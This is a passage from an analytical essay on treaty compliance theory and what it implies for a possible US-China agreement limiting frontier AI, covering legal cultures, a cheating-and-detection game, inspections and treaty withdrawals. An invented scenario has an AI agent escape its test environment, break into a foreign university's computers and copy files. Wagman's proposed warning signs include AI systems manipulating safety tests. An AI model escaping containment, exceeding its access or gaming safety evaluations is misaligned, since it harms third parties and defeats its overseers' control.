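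One of Koh's examples was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty permitted testing space-based defences. Senators and former negotiators objected, Congress insisted on the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was applying the traditional reading even though the president had wanted a different one. According to Chayes and Chayes, a special legal unit in the department checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules.

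Koh's process works most easily where people can challenge the government without losing their jobs. No Chinese legislator could do what the American senators did. Koh nevertheless rejected the idea that only liberal states take part, and China's controls on nuclear exports give him some support. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1997 it created an arms control department in its foreign ministry and issued nuclear export regulations. A community of Chinese arms control specialists grew up around this work. American pressure and incentives also contributed, which is compatible with Koh's account because, as Simmons points out, scholars who stress shared norms hardly rule out coercion as a way of spreading them.

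An AI treaty might enter the Chinese system in a similar way, through a dedicated office, technical standards and engineers whose careers depend on applying those standards. These engineers would make a breach more awkward, though they could not stop one that the leadership ordered.

### Different ideas of law

In *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions*, Kingsbury (1998) challenged the usual assumption in compliance research that everyone means the same thing by "compliance." Kingsbury argued that defining it as "correspondence of behavior with legal rules" makes sense to someone who already thinks of law as a body of rules, but that other conceptions of law lead to other ideas of what it means to comply.

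Suppose a government exceeds a training cap by 5 per cent, tells its treaty partner in advance and offers extra inspections. Someone who sees the treaty as a set of rules will call this a breach, but someone who sees it as a relationship that the parties adjust by consultation may think the government behaved properly and blame the partner if it withdraws from the whole agreement over 5 per cent.

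Some scholars have proposed dropping compliance from empirical research because of the difficulties it presents. Putnam (2019) calls this an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by separating facts from judgments. For example, two governments can both measure how much computation a training run used, even if they disagree about whether exceeding the limit was a violation.

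Chayes and Chayes expected that knowledgeable professionals would often agree on the legal merits of a dispute. *Is International Law International?* (2017), by Anthea Roberts, gives reasons to expect less agreement. It is a founding work of comparative international law, the study of how countries understand and use the same international rules. Roberts compared international lawyers and their textbooks in the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The lawyers differed in where they had studied, where they published and which cases they taught. Russian scholars mostly defended the annexation of Crimea and Chinese scholars mostly rejected the South China Sea ruling, while Western scholars generally took the opposite positions. Their training may explain part of this disagreement. But Chinese and Russian academics take a serious risk if they publicly contradict their governments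 on such questions, so their published opinions are poor evidence of what they believe.

The Estonian scholar Lauri Mälksoo traced Russia's position to an older legal tradition. In *Russian Approaches to International Law* (2015), he described this tradition as centred on state sovereignty and often presenting Russia as a civilisation distinct from the West. Russian lawyers have tended to see international law as a matter between states, and have been less willing than Western Europeans to give individuals a place in it. This helps to explain why the Russian government resists foreign judges who rule on its treatment of its own citizens. It also suggests that Russia would be less resistant to an agreement with the United States in which the two are equals and inspect each other. Mälksoo's account therefore gives a reason to expect Russia's conduct to vary with a treaty's design.

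In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), Tom Ginsburg argued that authoritarian governments increasingly use international law to help one another stay in power. One of his main examples is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose founders included China, Russia and four Central Asian states. Its members cooperate against "terrorism, separatism and extremism", terms broad enough to cover peaceful opponents. Governments may keep such promises diligently because doing so serves their rulers. A good record under these treaties would show that the members can cooperate, but it would be weak evidence that they would accept limits on themselves.

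States can also use the same terms while having different aims. In a 2009 agreement on information security, members of the same organisation listed as a threat the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and moral or cultural life. A government with this view might count a chatbot's criticism of its leaders as an AI incident and expect its treaty partners to report and stop it.

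### Islamic law and the Gulf states

The political scientist Emilia Powell's *Islamic Law and International Law* (2020), which studies states where Islamic law forms a substantial part of the legal system, challenges the assumption that this tradition is hostile to international law. Islamic law and international law both include a strong duty to keep agreements. The Quran requires believers to fulfil their contracts and, when polytheists have kept their side of a treaty, to honour it until the agreed term ends. In 628 Muhammad made a ten-year truce with his Meccan opponents at Hudaybiyya and, according to the traditional accounts, returned a Muslim fugitive to them because the terms required it.

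Classical Islamic jurists disagreed about when a ruler could leave a truce. Some, especially in the Hanafi school, allowed him to end one that no longer served the Muslim community if he gave notice before acting against the other side. The tradition thus condemned a secret breach more firmly than an open withdrawal. Notice would be valuable in an AI agreement because it would give a partner time to respond. However, these religious duties give a foreign government no way to enforce a treaty against a modern Gulf monarch.

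Powell also describes a preference for settling disputes through mediation and conciliation. Islamic law has a long practice of *sulh*, or amicable settlement, which aims to restore relations between the parties. An international court usually names a winner and a loser, and its judges apply rules that may draw little on Islamic law. Powell tested this preference statistically and found that it varied with features of each state's legal system.

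Gulf states have used both mediation and litigation in their own disputes. Saudi Arabia spent years mediating between Qatar and Bahrain over islands and sea borders, but Qatar eventually took the case to the International Court of Justice, and both countries accepted its judgment in 2001. A preference for mediation did not prevent a crisis in 2017, when Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar. The three Gulf governments accused Qatar of breaking agreements made in Riyadh in 2013 and 2014, but they had kept the terms secret, which made it hard for outsiders to judge who had broken them. Qatar brought legal proceedings in several international bodies, but a political settlement that Kuwait helped mediate ended the boycott in January 2021.

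These habits matter for AI because the Gulf is becoming a major site for data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, Humain, to build its own data centres. If American firms trained frontier models there, inspectors checking compliance with a US-China agreement would need the host's consent, even if the host had not signed the agreement. A Gulf government might refuse a clause that required every dispute to go to court, but accept one that began with mediation. Because mediation can take months and a training run may finish in weeks, the agreement would need to let inspections continue during mediation.

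Islamic law would not govern everything at these sites. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone applies English common law directly, and companies can choose its courts for their contracts. An investor and a foreign inspector could therefore encounter different legal cultures in the same city.

### One reporting duty read in three ways

The following example is invented, and its governments are simplified types. A treaty says that each party "shall promptly notify the others of any serious AI incident", but doesn't define "serious AI incident". In each of three countries, an AI agent that a company is testing escapes its test environment, enters a foreign university's computers and copies some files. Engineers stop it after nine hours. It has injured nobody and done no lasting damage, and the company informs its regulator the next day.

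In a country where the wording of laws is often litigated, the regulator asks its lawyers what "serious" means, and they look at how other laws use the word. The European Union's AI Act, for example, ties a "serious incident" mainly to outcomes such as death, serious harm to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The lawyers conclude that copying a few files is not serious enough. The company's lawyers add that a formal notice might help the university sue. The government decides not to notify anyone and records its reasons in a detailed memorandum.

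Officials in a country used to consultation pay less attention to the definition. One of them telephones a counterpart abroad, describes the event in general terms and asks whether the other side is worried. The counterpart says no, so the official considers the duty met. Neither government has a written notice, so when new officials take over in the counterpart's government a year later, they find no sign that the incident was reported.

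The third country's regulator answers to a ruling party. Its staff recognise that the incident is politically sensitive and send the file to their superiors. China's Communist Party, for example, issued rules in 2019 on requesting instructions and reporting major matters to higher levels. Until an answer arrives, no one at the regulator wants to be the one to tell a foreign government that a national company has lost control of its system. The instruction comes after five weeks, and by then the partner has learned of the incident from the university.

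All three governments could sincerely believe they had complied, and each could also use its usual procedure as an excuse. Real governments mix these habits. American agencies clear sensitive messages with the White House, and Chinese lawyers argue closely over text in trade disputes. A different drafting change would help with each problem. A list of reportable events, including intrusions that cause no damage, would address the lawyers' narrow reading. A short written form after every call would preserve the consultation. Officials who await instructions would need standing permission, agreed when the treaty was signed, to send a first notice on their own.

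### Telling misunderstanding from bad faith

The institutional view is useful only if some evidence could count against it, because almost any breach can look like a misunderstanding if the state's own explanation is accepted. When a government blames weak capacity, its treaty partners can offer money, training or software and see whether its conduct improves. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tried this with missing reports, and Chayes and Chayes report some success. China and the United States could hardly claim to lack the technical skill to report on their leading AI companies, although either might lack the legal power or the staff.

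A government's disputed reading of a treaty is more believable if the government adopted it before needing it and would accept the same reading from its treaty partner. The Pentagon's missile defence rules do poorly on the second point. The legal unit applied them conscientiously, but they were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests that relied on design limits outsiders could not see. The American officials may have been sincere and still have claimed a freedom they would have denied to Moscow.

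The Krasnoyarsk radar is a clearer case. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government said for years that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Some American observers thought that Washington's failure to object to earlier radars up to 400 kilometres inside the border had encouraged Moscow. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Its location, its direction and the implausible explanation had pointed to a deliberate breach well before then.

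Under an AI reporting duty, a pattern of failures to report would often be more informative than a single failure. Suppose that twenty reportable incidents in one country become known, ten of them embarrassing to its government and ten not, and that the government had reported fourteen. If the six omissions are spread across both groups, confusion or poor administration is a reasonable explanation. If all six are embarrassing, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six omissions unrelated to embarrassment would all fall in that group only about once in 185 times.

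Even that pattern would not prove an intention to deceive. Where officials refer sensitive matters to their superiors, they are most likely to be still waiting for an answer about the embarrassing incidents. The partners could test this explanation by asking for a bare notice within three days, which officials could send without deciding whether the incident was serious. If the government refused to authorise such notices in advance, or if embarrassing incidents still went unreported after it had authorised them, its procedures would no longer be a convincing excuse.

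## The view that interests and detection decide compliance

Scholars in the rationalist tradition care more about whether a breach benefited the government than about whether it was sincere. They assume that governments pursue their own interests and have no particular attachment to law. On this view, a government keeps an agreement when others would probably detect a breach and the breach would do it more harm than good. Because no outside authority can compel them, the parties enforce the agreement themselves by cutting off its benefits when one of them cheats. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, describes such an agreement as self-enforcing, because each party adheres to it only while it gains more from staying than from leaving. If this is right, a ruler who stands above his own law may keep agreements that a government with independent courts would break.

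### Easy promises and demanding ones

Rationalists had to explain why states seemed to comply so well with treaties that contained hardly any penalties. Chayes and Chayes thought this record showed that penalties were mostly unnecessary. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts the record but attributes it to the kind of treaties states sign. Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so most treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway. The paper compares this to a school board member who finds that orchestras make few mistakes after losing 75 per cent of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

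They call an agreement deep if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Depth therefore differs from effectiveness, which is the change in conduct that a treaty produces. In their model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. A deal to cut these tariffs by 5 per cent holds if any breach brings back high tariffs for two periods. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment must last longer. Even a threat to end the deal permanently supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

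Several well-known treaties required less change than they appeared to. SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet arms agreement, required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent. Its limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol at first recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

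States have complied less well with more demanding rules. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships while the major powers were competing to build them. Japan broke the treaty's rules repeatedly and often secretly, and one Japanese and one Italian cruiser exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, although the United States could point to a clause that allowed extra weight for protection. Ambiguity in the treaty might excuse the carriers, but it hardly explains the false declarations of the cruisers' size. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

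Oil tanker rules show how compliance can improve. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Port inspectors could check for the tanks, and ports could detain ships without them, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Process theorists have treated this as a success for transparency, but the penalty had also risen. In AI, a rule about the chips installed at a declared site would resemble the tank requirement, while a rule about what engineers do with those chips would be closer to the old discharge limits.

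Downs and colleagues acknowledge two awkward cases, the INF and START treaties on nuclear missiles, which required large cuts without formal penalties. They hesitate to count these treaties as deep because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed at the time of writing. That may be fair, but if a change of government disqualifies a case, few deep agreements could count against their theory. Their evidence is a better reason to be suspicious of a high compliance rate than to accept a general rule that deep agreements need penalties.

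The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, shows how little a commitment on AI can require. It is a voluntary agreement between a government and firms. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly to set standards. A company could therefore comply fully without showing that it would stop a profitable training run.

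### What a cheater stands to lose

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman identified three ways a breach can hurt the state that commits it. Under reciprocity, the other party stops keeping its own promise. Under retaliation, the other party punishes the cheater even though doing so also hurts itself, for example by imposing tariffs that harm its own consumers. The breach may also damage the cheater's reputation, leading other governments to trust it less and offer it worse terms in later negotiations. Reciprocity works well as a threat under a training cap, because the victim can resume its own large training runs. It is a weaker threat under a reporting agreement, because a government that hides its own incidents may not care much about hearing of the other side's.

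Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states keep treaties for the same reasons they keep non-binding agreements, which are fear of retaliation or loss of reputation. They thought treaties between two states could solve some cooperation problems, but doubted that treaties among many states could solve genuine collective ones. If they are right, the United States and China would gain little by turning a political commitment on AI into a treaty, and a deal between the two would be more dependable than a global convention.

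In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) replied that Goldsmith and Posner were too quick to dismiss reputation. It can tip a state's decision when other considerations are close, even if it does not outweigh every other interest. In his model, others expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it loses no more than some amount X by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only if it loses no more than a smaller amount Y. A state changes its reputation by doing something that others did not expect, so Iceland would not improve its reputation by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Guzman concedes that other interests overwhelm the influence of law more often in national security than in trade, and both governments treat frontier AI largely as a security matter.

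A government can also show that it is serious by accepting a burden before the agreement starts. Simmons explains that a difficult ratification can separate sincere governments from opportunists, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to go through it. Ratification is a weaker signal from China, where the Party controls the legislature that ratifies treaties. Beijing could send a more convincing signal by admitting inspectors to some of its data centres before the agreement took effect. Washington could do the same if it preferred a political commitment that needed no Senate vote.

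Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations. After a breach, other governments lower their expectations only for agreements that are exposed to similar changes in the burden of compliance and that the state values no more than the one it broke. At the time, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but paid its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation judged it by its record there. By this reasoning, a broken trade promise by China would be weak evidence that it would break a cap on AI training. A breach by China or the United States of an arms control agreement that it valued highly would be much more worrying.

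Separate reputations do not necessarily weaken the incentive to comply. Guzman points out that if only a state's conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each decision there counts for more. The same may hold for AI, where a government could not repair the damage to its reputation from a hidden training run by paying its debts on time. But a good record can help a government deceive. Downs and Jones describe work by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds trust while the stakes are low and exploits it when they rise. A government that promptly reported minor AI incidents for several years could be honest, or it could be following this strategy.

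### A simple game of cheating and detection

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two governments have agreed to limit frontier training, and one of them is deciding whether to cheat while the other complies. It uses these quantities:

- c is what cooperation is worth to the government in each period.
- b is the extra benefit of cheating in each period.
- p is the chance that the other side detects the cheating in a given period, which ends cooperation for good.
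- L is what domestic legal restraint costs a cheater in each period, through lawsuits, resignations or trouble with the legislature.
- δ is, as before, the weight given to the next period relative to the present one.

A government that always complies receives c in every period, and the value of that stream today is c/(1 − δ). A cheater receives c + b − L in each period until the other side catches it. Since cooperation survives each period with probability 1 − p, cheating is worth (c + b − L)/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Setting the value of complying at or above the value of cheating and rearranging gives the condition under which compliance pays:

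(b − L)/c ≤ δp/(1 − δ)

The left side is the temptation to cheat, after subtracting legal costs, relative to the value of cooperation. The right side rises with the chance of detection and with the government's concern for the future. The table gives the lowest chance of detection per period that makes complying better for the government than cheating when cheating adds twice the value of cooperation (b = 2c).

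| Assumptions | Strong legal restraint (L = 1.5c) | No legal restraint (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, cooperation ends for good | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| δ = 0.7, cooperation ends for good | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| δ = 0.9, cooperation resumes after three periods | 20.5% | 82.0% |

In the first row, the government without legal restraint needs four times the chance of detection. Detection can therefore substitute for missing legal restraint, but inspectors would need to visit more often or see more, and each visit might expose commercial or military secrets. If inspections are reciprocal, both governments bear these burdens, which makes cooperation less valuable.

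Leaks are rarer in a closed political system, so the same number of inspections gives a lower chance of detection there, even though a higher chance is needed. But L depends on the project as well as the country. A classified American military run that no court or congressional committee could stop might have an L close to zero, and China would then need the same 22.2 per cent chance of detecting it.

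The second row shows the effect of a crisis that makes a government less patient. Inspections that deterred cheating in a calm year could then fail to deter it, even if the inspectors and the law had not changed.

The least realistic assumption in the first two rows is that cooperation ends for good after a breach. Downs and Jones find few if any cases where a state answered a breach by abandoning a treaty and refusing ever to join a similar one. After a while both sides would gain by resuming cooperation, and a cheater can foresee this. Governments also tend to prefer mild penalties because they may one day want to break the rules themselves, as many did under the post-war trade agreement when unemployment was high. If cooperation resumes after three periods, a government with no legal restraint complies only if the chance of detection is at least 82 per cent. If cooperation resumes after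 two, even certain detection does not deter it.

### If a short lead could be decisive

Because the chance of detection cannot exceed 100 per cent, a government with δ = 0.9 that faces a permanent end to cooperation always gains more by violating the treaty if b − L is more than 9c. If a secret training run were worth 12c, neither government in the example would comply, because even a legal restraint of 1.5c would leave b − L at 10.5c.

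Many people in Washington think frontier AI could offer a prize of this size. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that both countries sought a decisive advantage, and that Trump had repeatedly said the leading nation "wins". A decisive lead would also weaken the punishment, since a government that had permanently overtaken its rival might no longer need the rival's cooperation. But advocates have rarely explained how the lead would become decisive. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises American policy for resting on the fear that China might reach artificial general intelligence first and gain "unspecified advantages".

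The usual reply is that neither government can be sure a lead would last. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that Chinese models would match his company's Mythos model within about six to twelve months, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). A government that broke a treaty for a lead of that length might lose the benefits of cooperation for much longer.

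To add uncertainty about the lead to the game, suppose that a decisive lead would be worth 100c, but that cheating has only a 5 per cent chance of producing one in each period. The expected benefit is then 5c, and a government without legal restraint complies if the chance of detection is at least about 56 per cent. If it believes that the chance of a decisive lead is above 9 per cent, it will cheat even if detection is certain. Small differences in leaders' beliefs about AI could therefore affect compliance more than large differences between their legal systems.

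Amodei's estimate is also an imperfect guide to what a cheater would gain, because it describes a rival that is trying to catch up. A rival that had respected a training cap would start from further behind, so the cheater might gain more than six to twelve months. A government that is unsure whether a lead would last may also worry that its rival's would, which is a reason to cheat first.

Early detection could help more than certain but late detection. The game so far lets a cheater keep the benefit from the period in which it is caught. If the other side could instead detect a run before it finishes, it might deny the cheater any benefit by withholding chips or by starting its own run in time. With a benefit of 12c and no legal restraint, about a 57 per cent chance of such detection would be enough for compliance, whereas even 100 per cent was not enough before. This works only if the response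 is fast, and a government that has dismantled its own large training programme may be unable to restart it quickly.

### Wagman's proposal for a pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, applies similar reasoning to a proposed agreement between the United States and China. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries negotiate when to slow or pause AI development rather than how fast it should advance. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual rise in the use of computing power. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development work would slow or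 pause before anyone reached it.

Trump's adviser David Sacks has rejected relying on Chinese commitments about AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press. Wagman agrees that perfect verification is impossible but thinks it unnecessary, because compliance is the rational choice as long as cheating is detectable enough and its consequences serious enough. The game supports Wagman's view when the benefit of cheating is modest, and Sacks's when the benefit is very large or an undeclared site is very unlikely to be found.

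*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman 2026) recommends raising the cost of non-compliance on the model of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Expert panels would assess companies and states. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and a broad coalition such as the G20 would impose rising costs on the rest. In the first row of the table, a penalty worth as much as all the lost future cooperation would halve the chance of detection needed for compliance without legal restraint, from about 22 to 11 per cent.

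The financial model works best against countries that need access to other countries' banks. The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, and other members of a coalition might not dare to punish either. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine, but in October 2024 it again declined to put Russia on its blacklist. A panel that found a violation in an American or Chinese laboratory could expect at least as much difficulty in getting it punished.

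In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column in The Korea Times, Catherine Thorbecke argues for keeping safety talks entirely separate from the economic contest. She opposes trading tariff relief or access to chips for safety promises, partly because Beijing already suspects that such talks are meant to contain it. She wants each side to see enough of what the other fears and is doing about safety that suspicion does not become an excuse for racing. Her approach would raise the chance of detecting violations without Wagman's economic penalties. China may find it easier to accept, but a country that cheated would lose less if caught.

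Either approach requires both governments to value cooperation on safety for its own sake. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that Beijing does. Tech Times quotes him as saying that in earlier talks the Chinese side's first priority was catching up with the United States. If he is right, c is small in the game, which makes any given benefit from cheating more tempting. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, has spoken of a growing need for cooperation, but that is easy to say whether or not Beijing values it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised similar doubts about the American side when he said the United States could hold AI talks "because we are in the lead".

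Wagman's conditional brake should be easier to sign than a permanent cap because it requires little until the warning signs appear. For the same reason, either government's compliance before then would be of little use in predicting what it would do afterwards. The signs would also tend to appear when a breakthrough was close and the temptation to continue was greatest. Applying the brake earlier would reduce that temptation, but the evidence of danger would then be weaker, so a government that wanted to continue could dispute it more easily.

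## The view that all major powers put policy above treaties

If interests and detection decide whether states comply, a negotiator may learn little about the great powers by sorting states into law-bound and policy-first. Williams (2020), in *International Law with Chinese Characteristics*, says that China may refuse to comply when that suits its perceived interests, "like other powerful nations". In *Evidence on Chinese Approaches to Global Governance*, the political scientists Jones and Hameiri told a British parliamentary inquiry that the United States breaks international rules most often and that China is conservative by comparison.

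Some of Jones and Hameiri's figures support their case less strongly than they appear to. By 2017, other members of the World Trade Organization had brought 132 disputes against the United States and 39 against China. But China joined nearly seven years after the United States, so the rates are about six disputes a year for the United States and two and a half for China. Jones and Hameiri also count 76 American vetoes in the UN Security Council between 1971 and 2006 and only two Chinese ones, but vetoes are lawful. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is better evidence for their case, because most international lawyers consider it a breach of the UN Charter.

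### How American law treats treaties

American courts have long accepted that Congress may override a treaty. The Federal Judicial Center traces the explicit rule, known as the later-in-time rule, to *Taylor v. Morton* (1855). An 1832 treaty promised that Russian goods would face no higher duties than similar goods from elsewhere, but an 1842 statute taxed Indian hemp at a lower rate than Russian hemp. Importers of Russian hemp sued and lost because the statute came after the treaty. In such cases an American judge will apply the statute, although the United States still owes the other country what it promised. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), quoted in Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*, the Supreme Court said that enforcing a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor" of the governments that made it.

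*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) dealt with a treaty that Congress had not overridden. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him of his right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled in the *Avena* case that American courts must review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. The United States withdrew from the protocol that had given the international court jurisdiction, but President George W. Bush instructed state courts to carry out the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service.

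The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas. According to FindLaw's summary, a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress implements it or if it is "self-executing", meaning that it shows an intention to take effect without a statute and the Senate approved it on that basis. The Court looks for that intention in the treaty's text (U.S. Supreme Court, 2008). Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the United States broke an obligation that the justices agreed it had.

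Russia's Constitutional Court has also blocked international rulings, but in line with the government's wishes. The American justices blocked a ruling the president wanted to obey, so judicial independence made compliance harder. The same could happen with AI. If the Senate approved a non-self-executing treaty that capped training runs, and Congress then failed to pass an implementing statute, an American company could exceed the cap without breaking American law. Fox, Dubinsky and Roth, in *Supreme Law of the Land?*, see a "substantial diminution" of treaties as a source of law in the United States.

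The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but has no rule on leaving one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who holds the power. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. Congress can restrict the president, and in 2023 it barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Unlike the American constitution, China's statute on treaties requires the same procedure for leaving as for joining, although the Communist Party controls every body involved.

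### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to an AI verification commitment, because it sends foreign inspectors into private companies. It also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. The United States had little military reason to resist. Tucker recounts in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, more than a decade before the United States ratified the convention in April 1997.

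Compliance was still slow. The United States needed a statute before its companies could declare their chemical activities, and the Senate passed one only in May 1998. Leklem (1998) reports in *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain* that the country had by then been in "technical non-compliance" for over a year.

The act that finally became law in October 1998 contains several restrictions on inspectors, which are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*:

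- The president may deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security.
- If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- Inspectors may not see research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it.

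Before the act passed, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that a presidential power to refuse challenge inspections directly contradicted the convention. The power resembles Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law, under which carrying out a treaty must not undermine national security. The American exception applies to one treaty and the Chinese clause to all of them, but the effect on an inspector who was refused entry would be almost the same. The American exception has mattered little in practice, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

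A statute modelled on this one would cause serious problems for an AI treaty. Much of what inspectors would want from a developer, such as records of training experiments, is research data. The ban on sending samples abroad could become a ban on taking computer logs home for analysis. A judge might also find no probable cause to search a data centre if the only evidence were an unexplained rise in its electricity use. The warrant rule protects American property owners from their own government, so the rule of law could delay or prevent an inspection. The treaty's drafters could reduce the problem by listing the records that inspectors may see, since the American exclusions do not apply where the convention requires access.

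### Nicaragua's case against the United States

In early 1984 the Central Intelligence Agency, which was supporting the contra rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government, directed the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The US government learned that Nicaragua was about to sue at the International Court of Justice. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that, with immediate effect, the United States no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American states. In its declaration accepting that jurisdiction, the United States had promised six months' notice. The court held it to that promise and took the case.

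The United States stopped taking part in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case before the International Court of Justice, in January 1985. In 1986, the court found that the United States had used force unlawfully, violated Nicaragua's sovereignty and broken a 1956 treaty of friendship, and that it owed compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and paid nothing. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991. China acted much like the United States when it refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and then rejected the 2016 ruling.

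The domestic response in the United States was unlike anything in China after 2016. Newspapers reported the agency's role in the mining, both houses of Congress condemned it, and Congress later cut off military aid to the contras. White House officials then continued the aid in secret until the scheme became public in 1986. Courts, legislators and the press therefore made the policy harder to carry out, as the credible-commitment argument predicts, but they did not make the United States obey the judgment. The House of Representatives voted to resume military aid in the same week as the judgment.

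### Who has left which agreements

Both the United States and Russia have left or suspended major agreements, though they have often done it differently.

| State | Agreement | What the state did | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Withdrew, June 2002 | Six months |
| United States | Iran nuclear deal | Ended participation, May 2018 | None |
| United States | INF Treaty on nuclear missiles | Withdrew, August 2019 | Six months |
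| United States | Open Skies Treaty on observation flights | Withdrew, November 2020 | Six months |
| United States | Paris Agreement on climate | Withdrew, November 2020; rejoined, February 2021; withdrew again, January 2026 | One year each time |
| Russia | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Suspended, December 2007; withdrew, November 2023 | About five months each time |
| Russia | Open Skies Treaty | Withdrew, December 2021, after the American exit | Six months |
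| Russia | New START on nuclear arms | Suspended, February 2023; treaty expired, February 2026 | About a week |
| Russia | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Revoked its ratification, November 2023 | None |

In January 2026 President Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention that the Senate had approved in 1992. The American withdrawals mostly followed the treaties' exit clauses, but Russia suspended the CFE treaty and New START, neither of which provides for suspension. Unlike those treaties, the test ban has never entered into force. Russia pointed out that the United States had signed but never ratified it, and China has not ratified it either.

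Counting treaty withdrawals would be a crude way to compare the three countries. The United States withdrew from the INF treaty after years of accusations, which Moscow denied, that Russia had tested and deployed a banned missile. If the accusations were right, Russia had broken the treaty while remaining a member. Staying in the Paris Agreement does not prove compliance either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that only 57 of the 194 Paris parties had submitted their new national targets by September 2025, though the deadline was in February.

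China has not left a major arms control treaty, but it never joined the INF, CFE, Open Skies or New START treaties that the others abandoned. The European Parliament's *China's compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021) explains that China avoids commitments on national security and sovereignty and often excludes international arbitration. On human rights and climate change, China typically limits its commitments so that it does not formally breach them. Being selective in this way makes its compliance record look better.

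The accusations against China mostly concern national security and territory, including Hong Kong and the South China Sea. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong's system would stay unchanged for 50 years after the handover in 1997. The agreement has no exit clause, and in 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it a historical document with no practical significance. China has also suspended talks that no treaty required, such as the arms control talks with Washington that it halted in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Because frontier AI is a security matter, the European Parliament's account suggests that China would resist a demanding treaty before signing it. If so, its signature would mean more than usual, but the treaty would still concern security, where China's record is most disputed.

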